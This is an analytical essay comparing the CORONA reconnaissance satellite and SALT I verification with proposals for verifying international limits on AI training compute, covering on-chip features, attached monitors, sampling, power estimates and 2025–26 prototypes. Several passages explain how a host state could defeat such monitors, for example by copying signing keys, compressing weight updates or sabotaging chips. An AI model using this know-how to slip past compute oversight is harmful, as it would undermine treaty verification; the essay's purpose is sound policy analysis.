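McDonald (1995), in *CORONA*, counts eight failures before the first success, because he includes only launches with cameras. Perry (1973), in *A History of Satellite Reconnaissance*, writes that the camera missions had their own numbers, starting at 9001 with Discoverer IV. Discoverer XIV, the first success, was therefore mission 9009.

The National Reconnaissance Office counts 12 failures, Discoverers I to XII, and treats the recovery of XIII as the first success. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (1995) also counts the launch-pad accident, for a total of 13.

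Sources also disagree on the total number of launches. *Corona Facts* numbers the last launch, in May 1972, as 145, but the CIA's list of CORONA cameras adds up to 121. Most of the remaining launches carried a mapping camera called ARGON, a sharper camera called LANYARD, or no camera at all. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a total of 130 launches.

Twelve is the most useful count of failures for estimating how long a complete monitoring system takes to develop, because it includes the launches without cameras. Those launches tested the rocket and capsule, and the camera is useless if either fails.

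### What saved time

The narrower goal probably saved the most time. CORONA only had to photograph large areas and return the film, and its designers expected to replace it with something better within a few years. They left out radio transmission, the part of WS-117L that Killian and Land doubted. That was a good decision, because American photographic satellites still relied on returning film when Greer wrote his history in 1973.

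CORONA also used many existing parts. Thor was already a missile, Agena's engine came from work on a bomber, and Itek based its camera on an earlier Boston University design. WS-117L provided the tracking stations, and the air force had transport aircraft that could catch the capsule. Lockheed had been under contract for 16 months when Eisenhower approved the separate project. The first pictures came 30 months after his approval and 46 months after the contract began.

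Existing equipment was not always good enough. In one set of trials, aircraft caught 49 of 74 test parachutes. With one type intended for real missions, they caught only four of 15, partly because it fell too fast for the aircraft to make repeated attempts. The project needed a slower parachute and had one by the time the satellite was ready.

Covert contracting had mixed effects. The CIA had special legal powers to place contracts, and secrecy kept most outside officials from interfering. But the cover story required extra launch vehicles and some genuine scientific flights. Secrecy also made engineering harder, because specialists trying to control the satellite's temperature were not allowed to know what was inside it. At Vandenberg, crews had to launch in the gaps between passenger trains so that passengers would not see the rocket.

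Management was small and informal. Bissell and his air force counterpart, Osmond Ritland, divided the work as they went along and met the main suppliers every month. Lockheed's core team on the camera section had about 30 people. James Plummer, who ran the work at Lockheed, recalled that engineers could be designing a change by eight in the morning if it had been decided at two. He was describing his own team, but the speed of the April redesign supports his account. The vague division of authority later became a problem, and by 1963 the CIA and the air force were in a serious dispute over who should run the programme.

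Air & Space Forces Magazine also says CORONA had "unlimited budget authority", which does not fit the CIA's account. Money was available in the end, but it did not arrive automatically. Bissell complained in March 1958 of "being broke", and he later had to ask Eisenhower for more money because the original estimate had left out the cost of the Thor rockets. In January 1960 he apologised for requesting funds for tests that had already begun.

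The project survived because political leaders tolerated its failures. Eisenhower and the CIA's director asked about the failures, and senior officials discussed cancellation more than once. They continued because American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The U-2 spy plane could not cover enough territory, and officials expected the Soviet Union to shoot one down eventually, which it did on 1 May 1960, between the launches of Discoverer XI and Discoverer XII.

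The project tolerated failed launches, but a longer test programme in 1959 might have saved several of them without delaying the first pictures. After Discoverer VIII, a panel of consultants concluded that the components needed much more testing before launch. The project paused twice, for about two and a half months each time, and succeeded soon after the second pause. The spin rockets had exploded in ground tests before they failed on Discoverer XI.

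### Sharper pictures and fewer failures

Ground resolution is roughly the size of the smallest object a picture can show. It improved quickly after 1960, as the CIA, McDonald and the National Reconnaissance Office all report.

| Camera | First flown | Ground resolution | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KH-1 | 1959 | 8–12 m | Original camera |
| KH-2 | October 1960 | Probably similar | Minor changes |
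| KH-3 | August 1961 | About 3 m | Better lens and finer film |
| KH-4 | February 1962 | Similar to KH-3 | Two cameras for three-dimensional pictures |
| KH-4A | August 1963 | 2–3 m | Two film capsules |
| KH-4B | September 1967 | About 2 m | Less vibration and better exposure control |

The National Reconnaissance Office lists KH-2's resolution as about 3 metres too, but Greer describes it as little more than a repeat order of the first camera. Either way, most of the improvement came within three years of the first pictures. KH-4B took another four years and brought a smaller gain in resolution, though it gave operators much more control over the camera.

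CORONA returned its first picture two and a half years after Eisenhower approved the program, but it took more than five years to become dependable. Only one of the four camera launches after that first success returned film with pictures, and by August 1961 only four of 17 camera missions had produced usable photographs. By the end of 1963, the KH-4 had succeeded in 20 of 26 launches. According to the CIA, success was routine by the time the KH-4A entered service.

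Even after CORONA matured, it sometimes failed in unexpected ways. In 1964 a satellite did not respond to repeated commands to release its capsule, which eventually came down on its own in Venezuela. A farmer took it apart for tools and toys, and a photographer who heard about it telephoned the American embassy. American officers bought the capsule back and described it as a failed space experiment, although the charred film was clearly visible.

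### From the first pictures to SALT I

The United States built CORONA to find and count Soviet weapons, and the pictures soon showed that the United States had greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. By 1968, the satellites photographed enough of the Soviet Union to reveal new construction, so intelligence analysts could state that the country had built no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year.

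The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* argues that this confidence made it possible to rely on satellites in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969. The talks produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for missiles that could shoot down other missiles. The Interim Agreement limited intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles.

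Neither agreement provided for on-site inspections. Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side would check compliance with its own "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's or impede them through deliberate concealment. The phrase meant mainly reconnaissance satellites, which neither government had publicly admitted to having. The United States did so only in 1978.

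CORONA did little or none of the checking under SALT I, because it made its last flight in the month the agreement was signed. Newer satellites took over, including HEXAGON, which combined wide coverage with much sharper pictures. The Nixon administration had cancelled HEXAGON in 1969 to save money, then reversed the decision partly because it had assumed in its negotiating proposals that HEXAGON would be available.

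CORONA had already helped to check one agreement. In the summer of 1970 its operators changed a satellite's orbit to photograph the Suez area after Israel and Egypt agreed to a ceasefire. The director of the National Reconnaissance Office said the pictures provided a baseline for judging compliance. Neither country had helped to build the camera or approved it.

Most of the 12 years between the first pictures and SALT I had little to do with camera development. Analysts were confident in their counts by the late 1960s, and the resolution was already adequate for finding large missile sites. But the two governments still had to want limits on the same weapons. It probably helped that both had satellites, because the Soviet Union also wanted to protect its own.

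### What the satellites could not check

The people who ran the satellites worried that negotiators expected too much of the technology. In 1970 a National Reconnaissance Office official wanted the office's representative to "temper the optimism" about the satellites' capabilities. Their images could show where the Soviet Union was building a missile site, but revealed much less about how well a missile worked or what it carried.

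American negotiators considered banning tests of missiles that released several warheads at different targets. But satellites with several film capsules also released objects that fell back to Earth. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office examined the timing, place, weight, drag and propulsion of these objects. He concluded that no combination of these characteristics distinguished capsules from warheads clearly enough to define a ban that either side could check, and SALT I did not restrict multiple warheads.

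Anti-aircraft missiles raised a similar difficulty, because some American officials feared that the Soviet Union could secretly upgrade them to shoot down ballistic missiles. Photographs could show a launcher, but detecting an upgrade would require evidence from radar signals or tests. Allen warned in 1972 that the Soviet Union could deny the United States some of those signals.

In 1969, NASA proposed a more open approach: a separate satellite system used only to verify an agreement, which would let both sides discuss evidence without revealing secret equipment. The government did not accept the idea, so officials still needed to reassure Congress and the public about satellites whose existence they would not confirm.

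### How far the precedent applies to AI

The five milestones come out in an unusual order for CORONA.

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| First stated concept | By 1954 |
| Start of funded development | 1956 for WS-117L, 1958 for CORONA |
| First working prototype | August 1960 |
| Operation at planned scale | By 1963 |
| Approval for use | May 1972, for satellites in general |

Inspectors needed approval before they could use other devices, but CORONA was in routine use about nine years before the Soviet Union formally accepted satellites as a means of verification. The United States built its own cameras, so it did not have to authenticate them, and the Soviet Union had no chance to certify them. CORONA's operators still wanted the cameras kept secret, partly because they worried that the Soviet Union might otherwise build dummies to fool them.

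CORONA is therefore good evidence that a state can develop a difficult monitoring system quickly when it controls every part and badly needs the result. But CORONA's managers never had to agree on a design with another country, as Britain and Norway did for their information barrier, so the program is weak evidence of how quickly two rivals could develop a device they must share.

Repeated failure would also be harder to tolerate in a shared system. When a CORONA capsule disappeared, the Americans looked for an engineering fault. If a monitoring device in a rival's data centre stopped working 12 times, the inspector would have to consider sabotage each time, and the host might suspect the inspector of using repairs as an excuse to gain access.

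Even unilateral projects did not always succeed. LANYARD used CORONA's rockets and recovery system and was supposed to show objects about 0.6 metres across. Only one of its three missions was even partly successful, and it achieved a resolution of only about 2 metres. The government cancelled the program in 1963. ARGON succeeded on seven of 12 missions. CORONA is the best known of these programs because it worked, so treating it as typical would make crash programs look more reliable than they were.

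The closest equivalent for AI would be a state searching for foreign data centres itself, for example by looking for large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. A state could begin this monitoring before a treaty, and a later agreement could protect it with promises not to interfere or conceal, as SALT I did. But satellite photographs cannot show what the chips inside are computing, so an agreement that relied on satellites alone would have to limit something visible, such as the number or size of data centres.

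## How AI chips differ from purpose-built verification devices

Engineers built the CORONA satellite for one purpose, and their own government controlled it throughout. AI chips are commercial products, and the customer who buys them would often be the party under inspection. Inspectors could use the chips themselves for verification, as a secondary function, or attach their own separate devices. Some differences between AI chips and earlier verification equipment matter much more for one of these approaches than for the other.

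### Eight differences

| Difference | Earlier verification devices | AI chips | Effect on AI verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer and owner | Governments or inspectorates ordered them for inspections | Companies design them for sale, and the host usually owns them | Mostly slower |
| Number | Dozens to tens of thousands | Millions | Slower, mainly for attached devices |
| Circuits | Some simple enough to examine fully | Tens of billions of transistors | Slower for built-in features |
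| Product life | Often ten years or more | A new generation every year or two | Mixed |
| Equipment already in use | Inspectors could add seals and cameras to it | Most chips lack a feature that rivals would trust | Slower for built-in features |
| Physical possession | The host's, but some detectors stayed under joint lock | The host's, all the time | Slower |
| Commercial demand | Very small | Customers want some of the same security features | Faster |
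| Secrets at risk | Warhead designs and plant operations | Model weights and code | Mixed |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few companies dominate the supply chain, including Nvidia in chip design and TSMC in manufacturing. This is an advantage for verification, because a feature adopted by Nvidia would reach a large share of new AI chips. But most of these companies are in the United States or allied countries, so a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust a report from one of their chips.

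One estimate puts Nvidia's shipments of data-centre processors in 2023 at nearly 4 million, about 140 times the number of seals that the IAEA verified in 2021. Making a monitor for each chip would be a large industrial project, but inspectors would only have to examine a sample. If the host has tampered with a fraction f of the devices and an inspector examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

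1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the host has disabled the monitors on 10,000 of a million chips to hide a training run. An inspector who examines 300 monitors has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was disabled. The same sample would be enough for ten million chips if the host had tampered with 1 percent of them. If the run used only 1,000 of the million chips, the inspector would have to examine about 3,000 monitors for the same chance. The calculation assumes that an examination always reveals tampering, which is much more realistic for a simple device than for an AI chip with millions of times as many transistors as the 6502.

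People who could examine AI chips are expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Short product generations help because each new chip is a chance to add a verification feature, and owners replace old chips anyway. But if approving a chip took as long as developing a safeguards camera, newer generations would be on sale before it was approved. Inspection rules could also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

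Replacing the chips already in use early would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some owners might avoid this expense. O'Gara and colleagues say software updates could add certain functions to chips that already have features such as secure boot.

AI chips stay in the host's possession, a problem familiar to arms-control inspectors, who leave seals and cameras with hosts for months. Inspectors have sometimes stayed on site instead. Under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Resident inspectors at a large data centre could watch who opened the servers.

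The clearest advantage of AI chips is commercial demand. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that protects data while a chip is processing it. The IAEA had no comparable market for its cameras. But cloud customers mostly want this feature to hide their work from the company that runs the machines. An inspector needs the chip to report work that the customer might prefer to hide, and few customers would pay for that. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is very difficult to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security.

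A stolen warhead design is of limited use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) has a working model. Weights are large, however, so limiting how much data a monitor can send out protects them well. A spy would need about 2,700 years to copy one terabyte of weights through a monitor that could send one megabyte a day. But an important idea about how to train the model might fit in a few kilobytes and could leak on the first day.

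### A record built into the chip

Suppose an agreement requires a data centre to report which program each processor ran, on what data, and what model came out. The chip would need six steps to record this itself.

1. The designer gives each chip a secret signing key that its owner cannot read or change without leaving traces. Safeguards cameras and electronic seals hold similar keys, but inspectorates ordered those devices for the purpose.
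2. The inspector checks that the factory built the chip as designed, by scanning samples and comparing them with the design files. New START allowed the parties to dismantle sample detectors. Reliably matching a scanned AI chip to its design is still a research problem.
3. Secure boot checks the system software when the chip starts. The manufacturer normally decides which software to approve, though it might be possible to transfer that power to the inspector. The software check in TRIS, Sandia's warhead-recognition system, had a similar aim.
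4. As the chip works, its software writes and signs a certificate linking the finished model to the code and data that produced it. A safeguards camera also signs its record. But a camera only has to record the scene in front of it, whereas this software has to recognise models and data that the owner may have disguised.
5. The inspector's tests run on the model inside the protected part of the chip, which gives out only a pass or fail. This closely resembles an information barrier. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential tests of this kind in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation.
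6. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and check that no certificates are missing.

Most of these steps have a nuclear counterpart. The main difference is that the same chip runs the AI workload and reports on it, so any change that makes the report more trustworthy may delay or slow a product worth billions of dollars. Baker and colleagues say that leading AI chips have no region used only for security, which would be easier to protect, and that chip companies rarely ask outside laboratories to attack their products.

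Similar security features have a mixed record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related technologies, though the count also depends on how hard people looked. Breaking into an iPhone was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date.

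If an attacker finds a way to copy a metal cap seal, the IAEA can switch to a new design cheaply. But manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon of a finished chip, so the discovery of one could cast doubt on the reports from every chip of that type.

### A separate device on existing servers

The two parties could design an attached device together, as Britain and Norway did with their information barrier. Baker and colleagues recommend making it as simple as possible, identical for everyone and open to public examination. Each party would scan finished devices and take some apart. Technicians would enclose a network tap in a tamper-indicating case, and the tap would store a signed random sample of the traffic between servers. All of this resembles earlier inspection equipment. Flaws in a separate device would also be much cheaper to fix than flaws in the AI chips.

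An inspector can see what moved by looking at a photograph of a fuel cask, but would need a separate group of chips to check a sample of network traffic against the declared work. These chips would repeat part of that work. The inspector would supply and operate them, while the host would control the room and everything that left it. New START's detectors were also under joint control, but they never had to repeat any of the host's work.

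The inspector also has to choose which chips to use for this. Chips of the same type as the host's could contain the same hidden flaws. Imitating the host's chips in software on trusted hardware would take roughly 10,000 times as much computing, according to one expert. Having the host convert its program to run on the inspector's chips would take less computing. Even then, the host might submit a plausible record of work it never did, and no complete test for such forgeries exists.

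Chips often exchange data over connections that are proprietary or share a package with the chip, so the manufacturer would have to redesign that hardware to accommodate a tap that captured all the traffic. Relying on the manufacturer would remove much of the independence from chip companies that makes attached devices attractive. A tap between racks of servers is easier to fit but captures less. In either position, a tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the key.

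Power meters avoid these difficulties but give only an estimate. The total amount of computation C is

C = N × r × t

where N is the number of chips, r is the average number of operations that each performs per second, and t is the time in seconds. Suppose 100,000 chips each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for a year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. They perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If the estimate could be wrong by 10 percent, the host could hide about 1.3 × 10²⁶. A former American rule required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶, so the measurement error alone could conceal a training run of that size.

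Baker and colleagues therefore think attached devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing. That share becomes more dangerous over time, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability. More sensors would reduce the error, but the most precise version might need a sensor for every chip.

The history of seals, cameras and information barriers is a better guide to building an attached device than to building a feature into a commercial chip. It is a much weaker guide to the analysis software, which may take longer to develop than the device.

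### Why revealing compliance can reveal weakness

Neither route would help if the host refused the access it required. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this has been the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough that the monitoring state would probably catch a violation (the transparency requirement), but not so much about the host's forces that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

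Their model expresses the transparency requirement as an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, a state will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to cheat in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. S is the value the agreement creates, which the cheater stands to lose. G is what the cheater gains from success, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts future benefits. The left side is the expected loss from exposure. It includes λ because a successful cheater's new weapons also become known.

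Some invented numbers show why speed matters. Ignore δ and let S be 2, G be 8 and k be 0.1. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring must have at least a 28 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the required detection rate rises to 69 percent. Suppose the host rejects any monitoring that detects more than 50 percent of attempts because it reveals too much. An agreement is then possible only in the first case. Faster AI progress could rule out an agreement in this way, because a violator would need less time to gain an advantage.

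In the model, the host has no reason to limit monitoring that reveals only whether it is complying. Some agreement is then always possible, no matter how strong the temptation to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three historical settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

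These cases are good evidence that governments worried about exposure, but weaker evidence that exposure was the decisive obstacle each time. Iraq, for example, also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

### The trade-off in a data centre

Coe and Vaynman say the trade-off is worst when the inspected item shares a site with other secrets. An article in War on the Rocks applies this to AI, where the same group of chips may handle commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military work. A monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn which sites support national security, how reliable the country's chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise them in a crisis.

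In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections are safer at sites owned by civilian firms with no security role, especially in a country where a free press already reports much of what inspectors would see. A purely commercial American data centre nearly fits that description, though its owner would still want to protect trade secrets. Moving military work out of a data centre would make it safer to inspect, but the military site would then be an obvious place to hide a prohibited run. The parties would at least need to limit the military site's total computing power.

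The difficulty of verification also depends on what an agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman contrast making fissile material, which takes large, slow and recognisable plants, with turning it into a weapon, which a state could do quickly at any one of many military bases. Training a very large model is more like making fissile material, because it occupies thousands of chips for months. Adapting a finished model to a military purpose is more like building the weapon, because it takes far less equipment.

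Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are more pessimistic. They classified 24 weapons technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely each spreads through the armed forces and the economy. Agreements almost never emerged for technologies that were widespread and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. They call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

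Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But the technology had few uses, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learned little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not raise any wider security concerns. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

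This is probably the most important weakness in the nuclear analogy. But Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is about controls on military AI, which would require inspectors to work out what a particular system was for. A limit on the total computation in any training run would cover military and civilian models alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would still have to distinguish training from the other work that chips do, and AI would still be widespread. This narrower problem makes AI look more like warships or aircraft, which states managed to limit using their own intelligence gathering or restricted inspections.

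### Whether preparation would be enough

Baker argued in 2023 that the foreseeable problems of AI verification would mostly be no worse than ones nuclear arms control had overcome, provided that states developed affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets and started with a limited inspection system that they could easily expand.

His evidence is a series of comparisons:

- Secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. States let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuges, and American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their shape.
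- Cost. Rough calculations suggested that inspecting data centres would cost no more than very roughly what states already accept for nuclear safeguards.
- Law and custom. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and spread to all declared nuclear facilities. After the agency missed Iraq's secret programme, states let it look for undeclared ones as well. Changes that a majority vote could approve came years sooner than changes that each country had to ratify.

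The third comparison is the most persuasive, because all the strongest nuclear verification systems developed from weaker ones. The cost estimate predates the surge in AI chip sales and may now be too low. Baker also recognised that nuclear verification had no equivalent to checking what a computer had done. He relied mainly on mechanisms built into chips, but two years later he and his co-authors described their security problems as severe and unsolved. The first preparation therefore looks harder than it did in 2023.

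War on the Rocks makes a different objection, that the problems make each other worse. Better analysis helps an inspector detect a prohibited training run, but it also helps a rival work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports. Less detailed reports leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents can use to demand more intrusive checks. Because reports last, a state that agrees to share data today also has to consider what a much better AI system might infer from it years later.

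This exposes a gap in Baker's reasoning, because he compares the challenges one at a time. States overcame secrecy in one treaty and cost in another, but that does not show they could overcome both at once when solving either problem makes the other worse. Earlier verification efforts also faced this difficulty. The information barriers on American warhead detectors hid the faults that engineers had to find, and some states' demands for test-ban verification continued to exceed what seismology could do, even as it improved. Governments still adopted the test-ban treaty, but no treaty has yet used the warhead detectors. The difference with AI is that analysis improves faster, but the argument that this makes agreement much harder is so far based only on reasoning, not on trials.

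Much depends on whether a device can report compliance and almost nothing else, a property War on the Rocks calls "filterability". The Los Alamos warhead system reduced a very sensitive measurement to six lights. A single monthly pass or fail on total computation would reveal little to a rival's analysts, whereas minute-by-minute power readings would reveal a great deal. Baker's optimism is therefore reasonable for a simple limit at commercial sites, but much less so for data centres that mix commercial and military work, or for rules that depend on a model's data and code.

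Researchers could test filterability before any treaty exists. They could give an independent team a year of reports from a trial monitor and public information about the developer, then ask the team to reconstruct when the developer trained its models and where its hardware fell short. The team would have to repeat the test using newer AI systems, because a rival that keeps old reports can analyse them again later.

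## Published estimates for AI hardware verification, and the prototypes of 2025 and 2026

Published estimates of how long AI hardware verification would take to develop range from a few months to 12 years. Much of the spread comes from different endpoints and very different assumptions about how strong attackers would be. Some estimates run until a laboratory has working hardware, others until most large data centres have installed it. None gives a separate figure for the time a rival state would need to examine a device and agree to rely on it.

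### Estimates for features built into chips

Several later estimates build on CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its timetable depends on how determined the chip's owner is to cheat:

- Chip companies could change firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, within months. An update could add a location check, for example, but would give little protection against a capable attacker.
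- Tamper-evident hardware would take longer, and it works only if the host lets inspectors in from time to time.
- Tamper-proof hardware would take 4 to 8 years. It has to resist a state that keeps the chips in its own buildings.

Later authors also cite the report for an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of research and development, followed by 4 years of deployment. That estimate probably refers to a lower level of protection than the 4-to-8-year one. CNAS gave no cost estimate and seems to have assumed that chip companies would lead the work. So far, groups other than chip companies have done most of the work on tamper protection.

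A forecast from early 2026 started from CNAS's estimate of 4 to 8 years, which left out deployment. It subtracted about a year for progress since 2024 and added 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major data centres, for a total of 6 to 12 years. That would mean wide deployment between about 2032 and 2037. The forecaster was unsure about the one-year reduction and described the dates as feasible, not likely, because they depend on ample funding and cooperative chip companies from the start. If companies waited for governments to draft the rules, the work would take about a year longer.

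The forecast adds development time to deployment time, which assumes that installation starts only once the technology is finished. Data-centre owners could start earlier by installing partly protected chips as they replace old ones. That would save time, but a flaw discovered late might then affect millions of chips.

### Estimates for devices added to existing machines

A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) is a secure processor that monitors the data entering and leaving an AI chip. It sits in an enclosure that reacts to tampering, for example by erasing its data. A report on FlexHEG estimates that owners could fit its components to existing machines within 2 to 4 years if integration goes smoothly. The early-2026 forecast is longer, at 3 to 8 years for tamper-evident devices on existing chips, backed by occasional inspections.

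Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computing "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One scheme would need simple monitoring hardware in each data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides had verified and that could analyse secret data. They made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

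- Developers can train large models across many small data centres.
- Better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover even that secret work.

These assumptions make the technical conclusion more convincing, but they do not produce a schedule. Harack and colleagues sorted possible agreements by whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort. They assumed the five-year period and did not calculate it from the time each task would take. Rules on data-centre computing move from "no" to "yes". A system for detecting AI emergencies moves only from "no" to "maybe", and regulation of AI-enabled weapons remains limited.

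The shortest figure comes from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya makes it a design requirement that states could deploy the system in weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already make, but he has not built it.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes verification without new hardware. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI companies and use the companies' existing monitoring systems to read their messages, code and computing records. This could start soonest, but hosts would have to reveal far more than a pass-or-fail result, and inspectors would have to authenticate records that the host's own systems produced.

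The table places the estimates on the five milestones.

| Estimate | Milestones covered | Time | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, firmware | Funded development to prototype | Months | Weak attacker |
| CNAS, tamper-proof chips | Funded development to prototype | 4–8 years | Chip companies lead |
| FlexHEG on existing machines | Probably prototype to planned scale | 2–4 years | Smooth integration |
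| Harack and colleagues | Funded development to planned scale | "A few years"; five in their comparison | Serious effort by states |
| Early-2026 forecast, existing machines | Funded development to planned scale | 3–8 years | Inspectors can visit |
| Early-2026 forecast, tamper-proof chips | Funded development to planned scale | 6–12 years | Ample funding, cooperative chip companies |
| Cankaya | Approval to planned scale | Weeks or months | Parts already on sale |

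Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years falls within the forecast's range of 3 to 8 years for existing machines. That range is a closer match for their scheme than the forecast of 6 to 12 years, with which they seem to disagree, because the scheme relies on separate devices that both sides can inspect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported an estimate ranging from two years to impossible, which does not fit in the table because it has no stated end point.

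All these estimates are weakest on how long approval would take. Harack and colleagues want "politically viable" verification but don't estimate the time needed to win consent. The forecast's extra year is for drafting policy, whereas the British-Norwegian information barrier had not been approved for use after two friendly countries had worked on it for nine years. O'Gara and colleagues list the lead time for large-scale development as a question that still needs research.

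### What developers had built by late 2026

In July 2025, after interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues listed what was still missing, including suitable network taps, software to analyse their data, tamper-proof server enclosures and small computing clusters that both parties could secure. Developers have since demonstrated parts of such systems, mostly against attackers much weaker than a state.

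FlexHEG's developers had already shown an early prototype in November 2024. The demonstration supported the basic idea but did not establish that an enclosure could withstand tampering by a government's engineers. By early 2026 the device was not ready for deployment, and no FlexHEG project was active. Two start-ups were developing related parts, with Tamper Sec working on physical protection for existing servers and Earendil on hardware that would destroy itself if someone tampered with it.

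Lucid Computing's software runs inside the protected area of an AI chip. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, it can confirm whether a chip is running a particular model or being used for training, and it reports only yes or no. That would be a useful information barrier, but the article relies heavily on the company's own description and mentions no independent attempt to break the software. The check also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, because it depends on the chip's built-in security.

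Location checks are further along, because they need less new hardware and American officials want them for export controls. Nvidia appears to offer one as an optional feature. In one common method, a chip signs a reply to a server whose location is known, and the server times it. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance in kilometres is at most

d = 200 × t/2

because light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore came from no more than 1,000 km away. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. The owner might still cheat by copying the signing key to a device in the permitted country.

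This check is aimed mainly at smugglers and does not reveal what the chip is computing. Getting China to approve it may still be difficult. Free Times reports that China is suspicious of Western verification technology, partly because of a 2025 dispute over American lawmakers' suggestions that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and switched off remotely.

### Checking that a data centre only runs finished models

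Much recent work focuses on the narrower question of whether a data centre is only doing inference (running already trained models). Amodo Design, a British company, repeats part of the declared work and compares the outputs. A match is evidence that the chips ran an approved model, but it does not rule out a training run on spare capacity.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests three thresholds. The author would be confident that inference checks would substantially slow training if at least one of these were in place:

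- checkable work that accounts for more than 95 percent of a chip's computation
- memory wipes every few minutes
- recomputation that leaves less than 0.01 percent of capacity for hidden messages.

The author knew of no prototype that reached any of them.

Memory wipes matter because a training run has to store and share changes to the model's weights. An inspector could limit each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, which is probably enough for prompts and answers. Sending a full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would then take about 28 hours.

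But developers can compress their updates. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, shared updates once every 30 training steps and made them 146 times smaller than they would be as uncompressed four-byte numbers. At that ratio, an update for a trillion weights is about 27 gigabytes and takes 46 minutes to send under the limit. If 30 steps take five minutes, the limit makes training about ten times slower, which would hinder a large violation but not prevent it. However, nobody has shown that such compression works across the thousands of racks in a leading AI data centre.

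Wiping each rack every few minutes and reloading only approved models would remove the changes before they built up. Amodo Design's first test took about 24 hours to wipe a rack and prove that the wipe had worked, which is hundreds of times too slow, and it apparently left more than 100 terabytes of memory unwiped. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might reduce the time to about 43 minutes, which would still be roughly ten times too slow.

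Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof that an approved model produced an output. In small experiments, proving one piece of output took over a million times as long as producing it. Proving only a random sample of outputs would reduce the proving time, but researchers disagree about how many outputs could go unproved.

### A design that needs no shared chip

Cankaya designed his system to withstand the most advanced attackers, two rival states that each control all their domestic companies. He argues that researchers should mostly stop trying to build complex chips that both states can trust. Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. It takes years to make a processor that even one state's own security agencies can trust. Researchers have also shown how to sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon.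 This change leaves the circuit layout intact and is almost impossible to see with an electron microscope.
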